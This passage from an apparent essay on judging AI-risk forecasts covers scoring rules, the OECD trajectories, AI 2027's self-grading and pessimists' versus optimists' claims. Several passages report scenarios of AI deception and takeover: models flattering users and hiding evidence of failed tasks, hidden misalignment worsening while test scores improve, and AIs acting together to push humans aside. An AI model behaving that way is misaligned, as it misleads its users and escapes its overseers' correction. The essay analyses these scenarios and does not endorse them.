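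Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* acknowledges that the groups "are not monoliths" and leaves the question of which stories about AI matter to whom for future work. Without knowing how much weight each participant gave each story, we can't tell from the medians how much opinion moved within each camp. For example, a concerned participant whose estimate stayed at 20% might have completely changed her mind about how the catastrophe would happen.

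A survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations suggests that movement within a camp is common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that they rarely abandoned their original theory but often came away with a more nuanced view. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. One scholar said that each theory had "evolved a bit". These are self-reports, and people may find it easier to say that they refined a theory than that they were wrong.

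The team published its study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. By then, the Forecasting Research Institute had a first answer to a question it had raised in 2024, whether one group's short-term forecasts would prove more accurate. The institute found that superforecasters and experts had roughly tied on the 2022 tournament's near-term questions, and that both did substantially better than educated members of the public. Those groups only partly match the sceptics and concerned participants of 2023, and most of the 2023 participants' cruxes remain open until 2030. Even if one side then turns out to have forecast AI much better, the institute has left open how far anyone should trust that side's estimate for 2100.

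## When is wide uncertainty honest, and when is it empty?

Many published forecasts of AI progress by 2030 are extremely wide. A wide forecast may be the best anyone can do, or it may be a way of avoiding commitment. Scoring doesn't automatically favour narrow forecasts. Under the log score, a forecaster expects to score best when she states exactly as much uncertainty as she has.

### Why honesty maximises the expected score

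Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ but announces $q$. Her expected log score is

$$p\log_2 q + (1-p)\log_2(1-q)$$

Its slope is proportional to $p/q - (1-p)/(1-q)$, which is zero only when $q = p$. She therefore expects the highest score if she announces what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 60% chance that an AI company will delay its next model, but announces 90% to sound decisive. If the company delays, she scores 0.58 bits more than she would have with 60%. If it doesn't, she scores 2 bits less. By her own beliefs, she should expect to lose 0.45 bits by exaggerating.

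Other rules can reward exaggeration. If she received points equal to the probability she gave to the actual outcome, she would expect $0.4 + 0.2q$ points and would do best by announcing 100%. Public debate can work like this when people remember the bold forecasts that came true and forget the rest.

With more than two outcomes, the expected loss from announcing $q_i$ while believing $p_i$ is

$$\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

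which is never negative. Suppose someone believes there is a 10% chance that AI progress will stall by 2030, 40% that it will slow, 35% that it will continue at its present rate and 15% that it will accelerate. If he announces 97% for "continue" and 1% for each of the others, he should expect to lose 2.5 bits. If he shrugs and announces 25% for each, he should expect to lose only 0.2 bits. In this case, false precision costs him twelve times as much as false vagueness.

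### As sharp as calibration allows

An honest forecaster may still know very little. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007), Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery proposed that forecasts should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, and depends only on the forecasts themselves. Calibration is how well the forecasts match what happens.

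They tested this in a simulation modelled on weather forecasting. In each round, the computer drew a number $\mu$ from a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1, to represent the current state of the atmosphere. It then drew the observation from a second bell curve, centred on $\mu$ with variance 1. An "ideal" forecaster knew $\mu$ and gave that second curve as the forecast. A "climatological" forecaster ignored $\mu$ and always gave the long-run distribution, a bell curve centred on zero with variance 2.

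Over 10,000 rounds, Gneiting and colleagues recorded the percentile of the forecast distribution where each observation fell. If a forecaster is calibrated in this sense, about a tenth of the observations fall in each tenth of her forecast distribution. Both forecasters passed, although one never changed her forecast. Two more forecasters also appeared to pass, even though their forecasts contained deliberate errors. One was a teacher who had each forecast made by one of three students, chosen at random, who were all wrong in different ways.

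The log score does separate the ideal forecaster from the climatological one. On average, the ideal forecaster gains half a bit per round on her rival, so her expected lead after twenty rounds is 10 bits, or about 1,000 to 1. Her 90% intervals are about 3.3 units wide, compared with 4.7 for her rival.

The climatological forecaster isn't dishonest, and nobody without access to $\mu$ could do better. Her counterpart in AI predicts every year that progress will fall within the range of past years. Climatological forecasts are a useful minimum standard. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, an earlier conference abstract by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, calls a forecast sharp if its intervals are shorter on average than those of naive forecasts like these.

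### How to tell whether a wide forecast is empty

Checking calibration requires a long record, and nobody has one for AI catastrophe. But we can still examine how a forecast behaves.

The most useful check is whether the forecaster would give different probabilities under different conditions. If she would give the same ones whether AI investment triples or collapses, her forecast is vacuous. A 50% forecast that a coin will land heads isn't vacuous, even though it is as wide as possible and earlier tosses of a fair coin don't narrow it. Anyone who holds it would switch to 100% on learning that the coin has two heads.

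A forecast should also make some outcomes improbable and beat the base rate, which is the forecast of somebody who knows only how often such things happened before. The coin forecast does neither, because the coin is as unpredictable as the forecast implies. If a forecast about AI also does neither, the forecaster should be willing to say that AI is equally unpredictable for everyone else.

Uncertainty in a forecast for a fixed date should shrink on average as evidence arrives. The variance a forecaster expects to have later equals her present variance minus the variance of her future estimate, so it can't exceed her present variance. A single surprise can still widen a forecast. Someone who gives an event 10% and then sees evidence favouring it by 9 to 1 moves to 50%, which is as uncertain as a yes-or-no forecast can be. A forecaster may therefore be honest if her forecast hasn't narrowed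 after one year, but it's suspicious if it never narrows.

### A range from plateau to acceleration

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, gives a very wide range of possible trajectories for AI capabilities through 2030, from a plateau to rapid acceleration, with "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. The range comes from four scenarios that Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) developed for the OECD in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. As one input, they extrapolated the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people.

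| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Assumed growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much like those of 2025, with heavy human support | Stops at twice the 2025 length |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants for clearly defined tasks | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last |
| Progress continues | Do many digital tasks that take people a month | Doubles every seven months |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last |

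The range does change with stated conditions. Hobbs and colleagues describe what would lead to each scenario, such as a collapse in investment or AI systems speeding up AI research. They call the 10% in the last row "relatively arbitrary" and show how much the accelerated scenario's date depends on it. That scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, in 2034 at 3%, and in 2037 with no speedup.

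The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a pilot study on whether AI could soon make six years' worth of progress (2018 to 2024) in two. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. The forecasters' estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, presumably from the superforecasters' 8%, since the experts were already at 20%. That rise implies a Bayes factor of about 2.5, or 1.3 bits. These forecasters were uncertain, but they said what would change their estimate and by how much.

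The range does worse at excluding outcomes. Hobbs and colleagues judge that the evidence can't rule out any of the four scenarios, and one variant of the last scenario is superintelligence. They also assign no probabilities. A critic can't simply assign 25% to each scenario, because the scenarios aren't exhaustive and one can follow another, as when rapid progress until 2027 gives way to a plateau. The range is therefore not a diffuse probability distribution, and nobody can score it against a base rate such as steady doubling every seven months.

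Hobbs and colleagues asked experts what they expected in 2030. The answers matched the "slows" and "continues" scenarios, although all the experts thought a wide range was plausible. This information would have helped, because a reader who knows it will probably put less weight on the two extremes than one who knows only that there is little consensus.

Without published probabilities, it's hard to tell whether the range has narrowed. According to the 2026 edition, developments since January 2025 had largely been consistent with the rapid trajectories in the previous edition, which should have reduced the probability of an early plateau. The lead writers, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had started to respond to news by publishing updates between editions. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* covers a slightly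 narrower range, from slowed progress to a takeoff.

The bottom of the OECD range is specific enough to check. In the "stalls" scenario, which Hobbs and colleagues based on information up to October 2025, AI systems in mid-2030 succeed half the time on software tasks that take people about four hours. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was already at least 16 hours, so the scenario has failed for software, at least on METR's tasks. Progress could still stop at this higher level. But if forecasters say every year that AI may plateau at "approximately today's level", the bottom of their range rises with the technology and can never be proved wrong. To test the claim, we have to judge each edition by the level of AI when it was published.

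Scenarios without probabilities can still help governments, which is their main purpose. Some policies are sensible in all four scenarios, and governments can find them without knowing which scenario is most likely. But suppose a precaution costs €1 billion and saves €10 billion only if progress accelerates. It is worth buying if acceleration has more than a 10% chance, and a government can't tell from the range of scenarios whether it does.

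### Betting that the other side will be wrong

Some pessimists go further and claim that nobody can forecast the details of AI progress well. This claim has testable consequences. On LessWrong, a defender of Yudkowsky wrote that the journey is much harder to predict than the destination. People could use physics to predict that a probe would one day reach the Moon, but not in which year. Christiano, by contrast, claimed to know something about the journey, because he expected smooth progress. According to the defender, Yudkowsky had repeatedly proposed that Christiano list concrete predictions implied by smooth progress, and had offered to bet against the list as a whole.

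Turner objected that this would let Yudkowsky avoid stating anything. Christiano would take all the risk, and Yudkowsky would judge him against an unknown baseline in his head. Turner said he would think better of a formal proposal with fixed criteria and scores for both men. He contrasted this with his own theory of how training shapes an AI's values. He had once abandoned that theory immediately because of a single result, until he realised he had read the data backwards.

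Both have a point. Yudkowsky doesn't need a rival prediction for each item on the list, but he does need a probability. Suppose Christiano lists ten independent claims and gives each 80%. Yudkowsky, who thinks such claims are less reliable than they look, gives each 60%. If $k$ of them come true, the Bayes factor in favour of the sharp view is

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.6}\right)^k \left(\frac{0.2}{0.4}\right)^{10-k}$$

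| Claims that come true | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 9 | 6.7 to 1 for the sharp view |
| 8 | 2.5 to 1 for the sharp view |
| 7 | 1.1 to 1 for the unpredictability view |
| 6 | 2.8 to 1 for the unpredictability view |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 for the unpredictability view |

The sharp view gains 0.4 bits for each claim that comes true and loses one bit for each that fails, so the unpredictability view can win even when most of the sharp view's predictions come true. Ten claims may be too few, because if the true rate is 80%, there is a 32% chance that seven or fewer come true and the result wrongly favours the unpredictability view. The defender of Yudkowsky had also imagined a list of fifty tasks. With fifty independent claims and the same true rate, the sharp view could expect to gain 6.6 bits.

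Yudkowsky and Christiano would also have to agree on what "60% each" means when the claims aren't independent. Yudkowsky expects sudden breaks, which could falsify many claims together. Suppose he gives each claim a 20% chance of coming true if there is a break and Christiano's 80% if there isn't, and he thinks the chance of a break is one-third. His average is still 60%. But now six successes out of ten would favour Christiano by about 1.5 to 1, because so many successes would be unlikely after a break. Three successes would favour Yudkowsky by 86 to 1. So he should say in advance whether he expects failures to occur steadily or sees a small chance of many at once.

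Tamay Besiroglu, one of the founders of Mechanize, has offered a bet of this general kind. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, he and a co-author offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one event from a list would happen by 1 January 2026. They wanted to challenge people who thought AGI was close enough to justify emergency measures. Because the bet concerned the list as a whole, nobody had to assume that the events were independent. But the offer gave less information than a forecast would have, because even odds implied only that they thought their chance of winning was above 50%.

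### Using a range of probabilities

Yudkowsky might answer that he has no exact number, and that 60% is as arbitrary as 55% or 70%. Some philosophers and statisticians allow for this by using imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's belief with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The person learns from evidence by applying Bayes' rule to every member of the set.

Suppose someone puts the probability of the pessimist's model P between 10% and 50%. A result that favours P by 4 to 1 raises the bottom of the range to 31% and the top to 80%. This widens the range slightly, but after five such results it runs only from 99.1% to 99.9%.

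A person who wants to assume nothing might start with the set of all probabilities between zero and one, but then evidence short of certainty never narrows the range. Suppose the evidence favours P by 1,000 to 1. A starting probability of one in 100,000 rises to about 1%, and one in a million rises to about 0.1%. Every final probability between zero and one can be reached from some starting probability in the set, so the range stays the same. Philosophers call this inertia. It happens even if the set excludes zero and one, which no evidence could move.

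A person can avoid inertia by ruling out extreme starting points. With a starting range of 1% to 99%, five results that each favour the hypothesis by 4 to 1 raise the bottom of the range to 91%. But choosing 1% rather than 0.001% is a substantive judgement, the kind the wider range was supposed to avoid.

For events that repeat, such as the company audits, a milder solution is to let the initial probability of a pass be anything between zero and one, but give each starting probability only as much weight as two earlier audits. If eight of the next ten models pass, the range narrows to between 8/12 and 10/12, or 67% to 83%. After 80 passes out of 100, it is 78% to 80%. This works well for estimating how often AI systems misbehave, but it doesn't directly help with human extinction, which can't be observed repeatedly.

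An imprecise probability also affects which bets a person will take. Consider a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens. On the usual cautious rule, someone whose range for the event is 20% to 60% will buy the ticket for less than 20 cents and sell it for more than 60 cents, but won't trade at prices in between. Someone whose range is 0% to 100% refuses every bet. That may be honest, but he can't claim to know that a confident pessimist or optimist is wrong.

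### When poor forecasts are part of the argument

Some pessimists reply that their lack of good near-term forecasts is what their argument implies. One LessWrong participant wrote that predictions of disaster rest on our not understanding in detail how AI will work, so it isn't strange that people who make them can't predict much else. Some of the dangers may also have no visible precursors, which is part of what makes them dangerous.

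This defence is reasonable but limited. A missing prediction counts against a theory only if the theory implied there should have been one. For example, it would be fair to criticise an argument for doom that implied every AI as large as Claude would be obviously sociopathic, but not one that implied nothing about Claude.

However, a pessimist who uses the defence is making a forecast about how well experts can predict AI, and that forecast could be wrong. Suppose he gives a 70% chance that experts will predict the next two years of AI badly, and an optimist gives it 50%. Relative to the optimist, the pessimist gains about half a bit if they predict badly and loses about 0.7 bits if they predict well.

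The defence also makes a very high probability of catastrophe harder to justify. If nobody understands how advanced AI will work, that ignorance would normally make us less certain about the outcome too. A participant in the same discussion thought hard-to-test claims were suspicious only when people held them with high confidence. The Moon example avoids this problem only because people had tested the laws of motion and gravity on falling objects and planets long before anyone built a suitable rocket. A pessimist who is 95% sure of catastrophe needs a comparable principle that holds however AI develops and that people have been able to test elsewhere.

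## Are the pessimists' stated models diffuse or sharp?

Yudkowsky and Soares think they have a principle of this kind. They sort predictions into hard calls, which nobody can make reliably, and easy calls, which a careful person with enough background knowledge can make. In the passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his *Book Review*, they treat the exact date of an invention as a hard call. They think it is relatively easy to predict that somebody will eventually build whatever looks possible under the laws of physics, and they count the fate of humanity after superintelligence as an easy call.

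Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes the pessimists' example of a lottery ticket. Nobody can predict tomorrow's numbers, but the buyer can be almost certain of losing. If the lottery draws six numbers from 49, a sensible forecast gives each of about 14 million combinations the same probability, which gives a ticket a 0.9999999 probability of losing. This forecast is as diffuse as possible about which numbers will be drawn but extremely sharp about whether the ticket will lose, so a critic who calls a view vague has to say which question it is vague about.

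### Near-certainty about the end

Yudkowsky and Soares state without hedging that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, though Mowshowitz, who mostly agrees with them, would add "probably". Their forecast is sharp but conditional on someone building superintelligence. Nobody has, so the forecast has not been tested, and it includes no probabilities for whether or when anyone will. On timing, they write on their book's website, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, that "nobody knows right now".

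Part of the book tells a story in which an AI called Sable wipes out humanity. *One Extinction Scenario*, also on the website, says the story "isn't a prediction", because a path made of many choices becomes improbable even when each choice is plausible. (If each of twenty steps has an 80% chance, the whole path has about a 1% chance.) Finding an unlikely detail in the story therefore doesn't refute anything Yudkowsky and Soares asserted, nor can they claim credit if a detail comes true.

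In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares sketch three other ways their story could start. Somebody might find a breakthrough in long-term memory or in learning from less data. Language models might stop improving, and progress might stall for years until researchers find a better algorithm. Or AI might improve gradually while people patch its faults, and things might go mostly fine until one day AIs acting together could push humans aside. These three cover most of what could happen in 2027. Yudkowsky and Soares don't assign them probabilities, so they make no forecast of the path, rather than a diffuse one. For most of the gradual story, an observer would see the same things as if companies were fixing the faults permanently.

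The pessimists' models are diffuse about what a superintelligence would want but sharp about whether its preferences would match ours. The pessimists call those preferences "practically impossible to predict", yet also "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours. The second claim would follow from the number of possible goals if each were equally likely, like the combinations in a lottery. But AI companies select, however imperfectly, for behaviour that people approve of, so the share of possible goals that are friendly doesn't tell us how often training produces a friendly one. Yudkowsky and Soares know this and argue that training misses its target, as evolution did when it selected for reproduction and produced people who use birth control. Their forecast is sharp because of that argument about training, not because of the number of possible goals.

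### Can an endpoint be easier to predict than the path to it?

A model can predict an outcome sharply even when it can't predict the path to it. If someone flicks a marble around the inside of a salad bowl, its path depends on the angle and force of the flick, which are hard to measure. But friction slows the marble, and it comes to rest at the bottom whichever way it went.

With weather, by contrast, the early part of the path is easier to predict than where it leads, because small errors in today's measurements grow. A forecaster can do well for tomorrow but hardly better than the seasonal average for a particular day next month. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves compare the order of future breakthroughs to the weather a month from now.

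Differences between starting points shrink in the bowl and grow in the atmosphere. To see which case AI resembles, let $D$ be the catastrophe and split its probability by path:

$$\Pr(D) = \sum_i \Pr(\text{path}_i)\,\Pr(D \mid \text{path}_i)$$

If $D$ has a 95% chance on every path, its overall probability is 95% however the paths are weighted, and nobody needs to forecast the path. This is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by an easy call. But suppose an onlooker accepts 95% for the breakthrough and for the long stall, and gives the gradual path only 30%, because it leaves time to learn from mistakes. With equal weights, her overall probability is 73%. If she gives the gradual path a weight of 80%, it is 43%. Her estimate of $D$ therefore depends on forecasting the path, which is the hard call.

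Lawfare, a publication on law and security, called the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions. These are how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could really overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The last concerns the path. If an onlooker gives the pessimists a 90% chance of being right on each question, assuming they are right on the earlier ones, she should give their thesis a 73% chance. To reach 95%, she would need about 98% on each.

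Yudkowsky and Soares write that ten or a hundred stories would make their case more convincing than one, and they invite unpersuaded readers to write their own. In their experience, optimistic stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. Writing a story can expose a hidden assumption, but a hundred stories that end badly don't show that a bad ending is more likely than not, since the writer chooses which ones to tell. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. We can predict where the marble will stop because people have seen many objects roll downhill, but we have no such record of civilisations building superintelligence.

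### A scenario with dates

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, which instead describes, period by period, how AI might go from unreliable assistants to superintelligence, with figures for computing power, test scores and company revenue. They complained that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague" and said their goal was "predictive accuracy", though they were depicting one of many possible futures.

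Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a specific hypothesis is valuable even if it is unlikely. The scenario's title caused some confusion about how likely the authors thought the scenario was. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later.

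The scenario gives numbers but no spread around them, so its sharpness is hard to score. It forecast that the best AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The actual best was 74.5%. If we read the forecast as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, it missed by 3.5 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it missed by about one, and the probability density at 74.5% is about 80 times as high. The wider curve therefore scores 6.3 bits better, and a critic or a defender could choose either reading.

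### How the authors graded themselves

The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo, Lifland and others work, published its own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in February 2026. The table lists some of the forecasts the assessment covered.

| Forecast for 2025 | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
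| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

For each quantitative forecast, they estimated a pace multiplier, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. They averaged the multipliers within categories such as computing power and revenue, then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. They summarised this as roughly 65%. Across the 15 individual forecasts, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 forecasts concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace but which they considered less central.

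Some grades depended on choices the scenario had left open. On the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they first published, which contained an error. The lowest grade was for "uplift", the speed-up that AI gives to software research. On the blog Second Thoughts, one grader explained that it was low mainly because the graders had changed their minds about the absolute level of uplift, not about how fast it was growing.

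The pace multiplier is a useful estimate, but it can't serve as a score because it doesn't measure how probable the scenario had made the results. "*AI 2027* at 65% speed" is a new hypothesis fitted to the results of 2025, so only results from 2026 onwards can count in its favour. The method allows for the possibility that events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but it has no stated threshold for how large a departure would count.

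A better comparison is with other forecasts made at about the same time. AI Futures Project mentions a survey whose respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025; the actual figure was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. So *AI 2027* probably did better than the survey on revenue, while both were too optimistic about the coding test. One LessWrong commenter thought the scenario read like the default forecast in well-informed circles in 2025. If so, its successes are evidence that those circles forecast better than the rest of the public, but not that *AI 2027* was better than other forecasts from the same circles.

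The same people wrote the scenario and judged it. They published their forecasts and verdicts in a spreadsheet, so others can check the numbers, but the verbal forecasts are easier to grade generously. One reader complained that they had never defined how "frequently" companies would update their models, and would have given that forecast a B or B minus. They admitted that a long passage on how companies train models to follow written principles was already true when they published it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo got nearly everything right in his earlier scenario, from 2021, with exceptions such as a rise in AI propaganda that failed to appear, but the post's writer also worked with him on *AI 2027*.

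### From behind schedule to ahead of it

By August 2026 the grade had risen. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90%. They had also dropped the mid-2025 test scores and late-2025 computing forecasts from the calculation, so the old and new figures aren't directly comparable. Dropping old forecasts makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it means the new figure no longer counts the SWE-bench miss. The largest remaining error was in the forecast of public attention to AI, at least as measured by the survey they had chosen. They also judged that "China Wakes Up", the scenario's section on mid-2026, had mostly not happened, because China had apparently not consolidated its AI projects, though they acknowledge that they aren't experts on China.

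The same update gave probability distributions for the date an "automated coder" will arrive, which show how much the three forecasters differ. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than give it up.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
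| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the arrival of the automated coder spans just over three years, while Lifland's spans 43, although both men co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's forecast will score better than Lifland's if the automated coder arrives when he expects, and worse if it doesn't. Kokotajlo also moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), after new models did better on METR's tasks than he and his coauthors had expected.

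In November 2026 the group published a much larger change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put it five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down.

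This vindicates the 2025 scenario more than it does its authors' latest model. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of that model, the most aggressive of the three, had assigned less than 4% to a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, the outcome carried at least 4.6 bits of surprise under his version, and a forecaster who had given it 20% would have scored at least 2.3 bits better. The authors can score either the old scenario or their updated forecasts, but they can't choose after seeing which did better. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that neither of METR's main results surprised him, but that can't be scored in his favor unless he had recorded a probability.

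The evidence on speed is also less settled than the update suggests. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, and Anthropic redacted some of the key findings in METR's report. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on tests. He also says that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* forecast. Both findings could be true, because AI could speed up research overall while failing at long, messy projects. But a pessimist who cites only METR's figure leaves out the test that is less favourable to their case.

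Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2021, now expects very rapid progress and potential takeover by AIs within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The forecast as reported there has a time frame but no probability, so if nothing happens within twelve months, we will know only roughly how wrong he was.

### How much of this concerns misalignment?

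Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings to *AI 2027*, a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending, which start from roughly the same premises. All the predictions graded so far concern events before the endings diverge. Believers in either ending would have made the same forecasts for revenue, computing power and test scores, so the Bayes factor between the endings is 1. The scenario's successful forecasts make catastrophe more probable only for someone who already thinks faster progress is more dangerous.

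The scenario does contain a few statements about near-term behaviour. It says that in late 2025 the leading model often flatters its users and, in a few staged demonstrations, hides evidence that it failed at a task. It also says that ordinary use no longer produces incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google model telling a user to die. This last forecast is reassuring, and Grok's "MechaHitler" episode may have contradicted it. A footnote limited the claim to behaviour that users hadn't encouraged, and AI Futures Project found it unclear whether Grok's counted. (The break-in at Hugging Face came later and happened during a test.)

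A reader of the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* commented that it graded capabilities rigorously, while claims about alignment remained "essentially unfalsifiable at the prediction stage". This overstates the problem, since the forecast about incidents could have failed and perhaps did. But the scenario's main claim about alignment, that hidden misalignment gets worse while models look better and better on tests, is indeed hard to test from outside. Suppose the scenario gives improving test results a probability of 0.9 and an optimist gives them 0.95. Better results would then favour the optimist by less than a tenth of a bit. Worse results would favour the scenario by one bit, even though it predicts better ones. The reader hoped that research on the internal workings of models would one day measure alignment directly, which would let both sides state probabilities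 for something they disagree about.

### Yudkowsky's older predictions

Pessimists were making predictions long before *AI 2027*. In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's earlier predictions to judge how much weight other people should give to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk. He argued that Yudkowsky had made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about technology at each stage of his career. As a young man, for example, Yudkowsky had thought that nanotechnology, the building of molecular-scale machines, was likely to kill everyone within a decade. Garfinkel also argued that in the early and mid-2000s nobody had good enough arguments to be very confident of a fast takeoff.

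The nanotechnology forecast was sharp enough to be scored. "Likely" means more than 50%, so when the decade passed without such a catastrophe, anyone who had given it almost no chance scored over one bit better than Yudkowsky. His view on takeoff speed couldn't be scored this way, because no takeoff had happened. There Garfinkel was judging whether the available arguments justified Yudkowsky's confidence, which the log score doesn't measure.

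Some readers objected that the nanotechnology prediction was no more relevant than anyone's foolish school essay. Garfinkel replied that few young people start an organisation and devote years of work to such a belief, and that this one strikingly resembles what Yudkowsky says about AI now. That resemblance makes the prediction one of the few resolved cases that bear on how well Yudkowsky predicts endpoints, rather than the speed of progress, which he and Christiano bet on, though it is only one case from very early in his career.

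A more serious weakness of Garfinkel's method, which he admitted, is that he chose the examples that came to mind first. He called them "cherry-picked" in the original post. After the discussion, he said that he should have explained more clearly how he chose them, and that he should have either defended his conclusion about deference better or dropped it. A collection of failures can't show how often someone fails, just as Yudkowsky and Soares's list of six kinds of chatbot misbehaviour can't show how often chatbots misbehave.

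Another critic objected that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. Most people, the critic argued, have no failed predictions this large only because they never made large claims, so a review like Garfinkel's rewards those who stay quiet. The critic thought that deference should mainly guide which ideas people take seriously, and pointed out that effective altruists had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's views. Garfinkel answered that being original is different from giving reliable probabilities. By 2022 his readers already took AI risk seriously, and they needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%.

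The critic is right that people shouldn't score well by making no predictions. We can avoid this by comparing Yudkowsky with others on questions they also answered, such as the Olympiad bet, where he beat Christiano by one bit. But Garfinkel has the better argument about the use of Yudkowsky's probabilities, because an original thinker can be the first to propose a hypothesis and still give it far too high a probability.

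### "They predicted nothing" and "their predictions failed"

Critics say that pessimists' claims are too vague to predict anything, and also that their predictions have failed. Both charges can be true of the same person only if they concern different claims, because a claim that gave no probability to any observation could not have failed.

The criticism that the pessimists' predictions failed applies to the nanotechnology forecast and parts of *AI 2027*, such as the coding score and the section on China. The criticism that they predicted nothing applies to what Yudkowsky and Soares say about the date of superintelligence and the years before it. Neither criticism applies to their claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, which assigns a very high probability to a definite outcome but can't be tested yet because superintelligence doesn't exist.

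Critics could fault MIRI's older remarks about human values either as failed predictions or as too vague to predict anything, since people still dispute whether they were forecasts about systems like GPT-4. But a critic who penalises MIRI fully for a failed prediction and also says its theory was always empty is relying on two incompatible readings.

The table sorts the main statements by subject. "Silent" means that a statement contains no probabilities, even if it describes events in detail.

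| Claim | Yudkowsky and Soares | *AI 2027* and its authors' updates | Resolved by November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint: what superintelligence does to humanity | Sharp: everyone dies, if people build it with current methods | Silent: two endings, with no probability on either in the scenario | No |
| Speed: when powerful AI arrives | Silent: "nobody knows" | Sharp dates in the scenario; the authors' own distributions run from fairly sharp (Kokotajlo) to diffuse (Lifland) | Partly: behind schedule in 2025, with conflicting evidence in late 2026 |
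| Mechanism: what AI wants and how it takes over | Diffuse about its goals, silent about the route | Silent: one detailed route among many | No |
| Near-term behaviour: how AI acts before it could take over | Silent in advance, apart from disputed readings of older texts | Fairly sharp on a few points, such as no extreme unprompted incidents in late 2025 | Partly: Grok may be a counterexample |

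## Are the optimists' stated models diffuse or sharp?

Some optimists expect AI to become very powerful and think people will be able to control it. Others expect it to change society slowly, because firms, regulators and users take years to adopt each new ability. Evidence against one of these views may not affect the other. If AI took over most office work next year, the case for slow adoption would fail, but someone who expects powerful, controllable AI might have predicted it.

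### "You do get what you train for"

Barnett and colleagues expect AI to be controllable. Besides criticising Yudkowsky and Soares, they claim that training shapes an AI's motives predictably, that repeated testing and repair makes AI safer, and that the most plausible future risks have precedents in existing systems. They give no probabilities, so readers have to infer from the wording what each claim rules out.

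In their argument about motives, Barnett and colleagues respond to the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly. Barnett and colleagues think this is closer to how a human brain learns. For example, if everyone around a child considers it immoral to lend money at interest, the child will very probably come to think so too. A pessimist could answer that the child already has a human brain, so the example doesn't show that a different kind of learner would absorb the same lesson.

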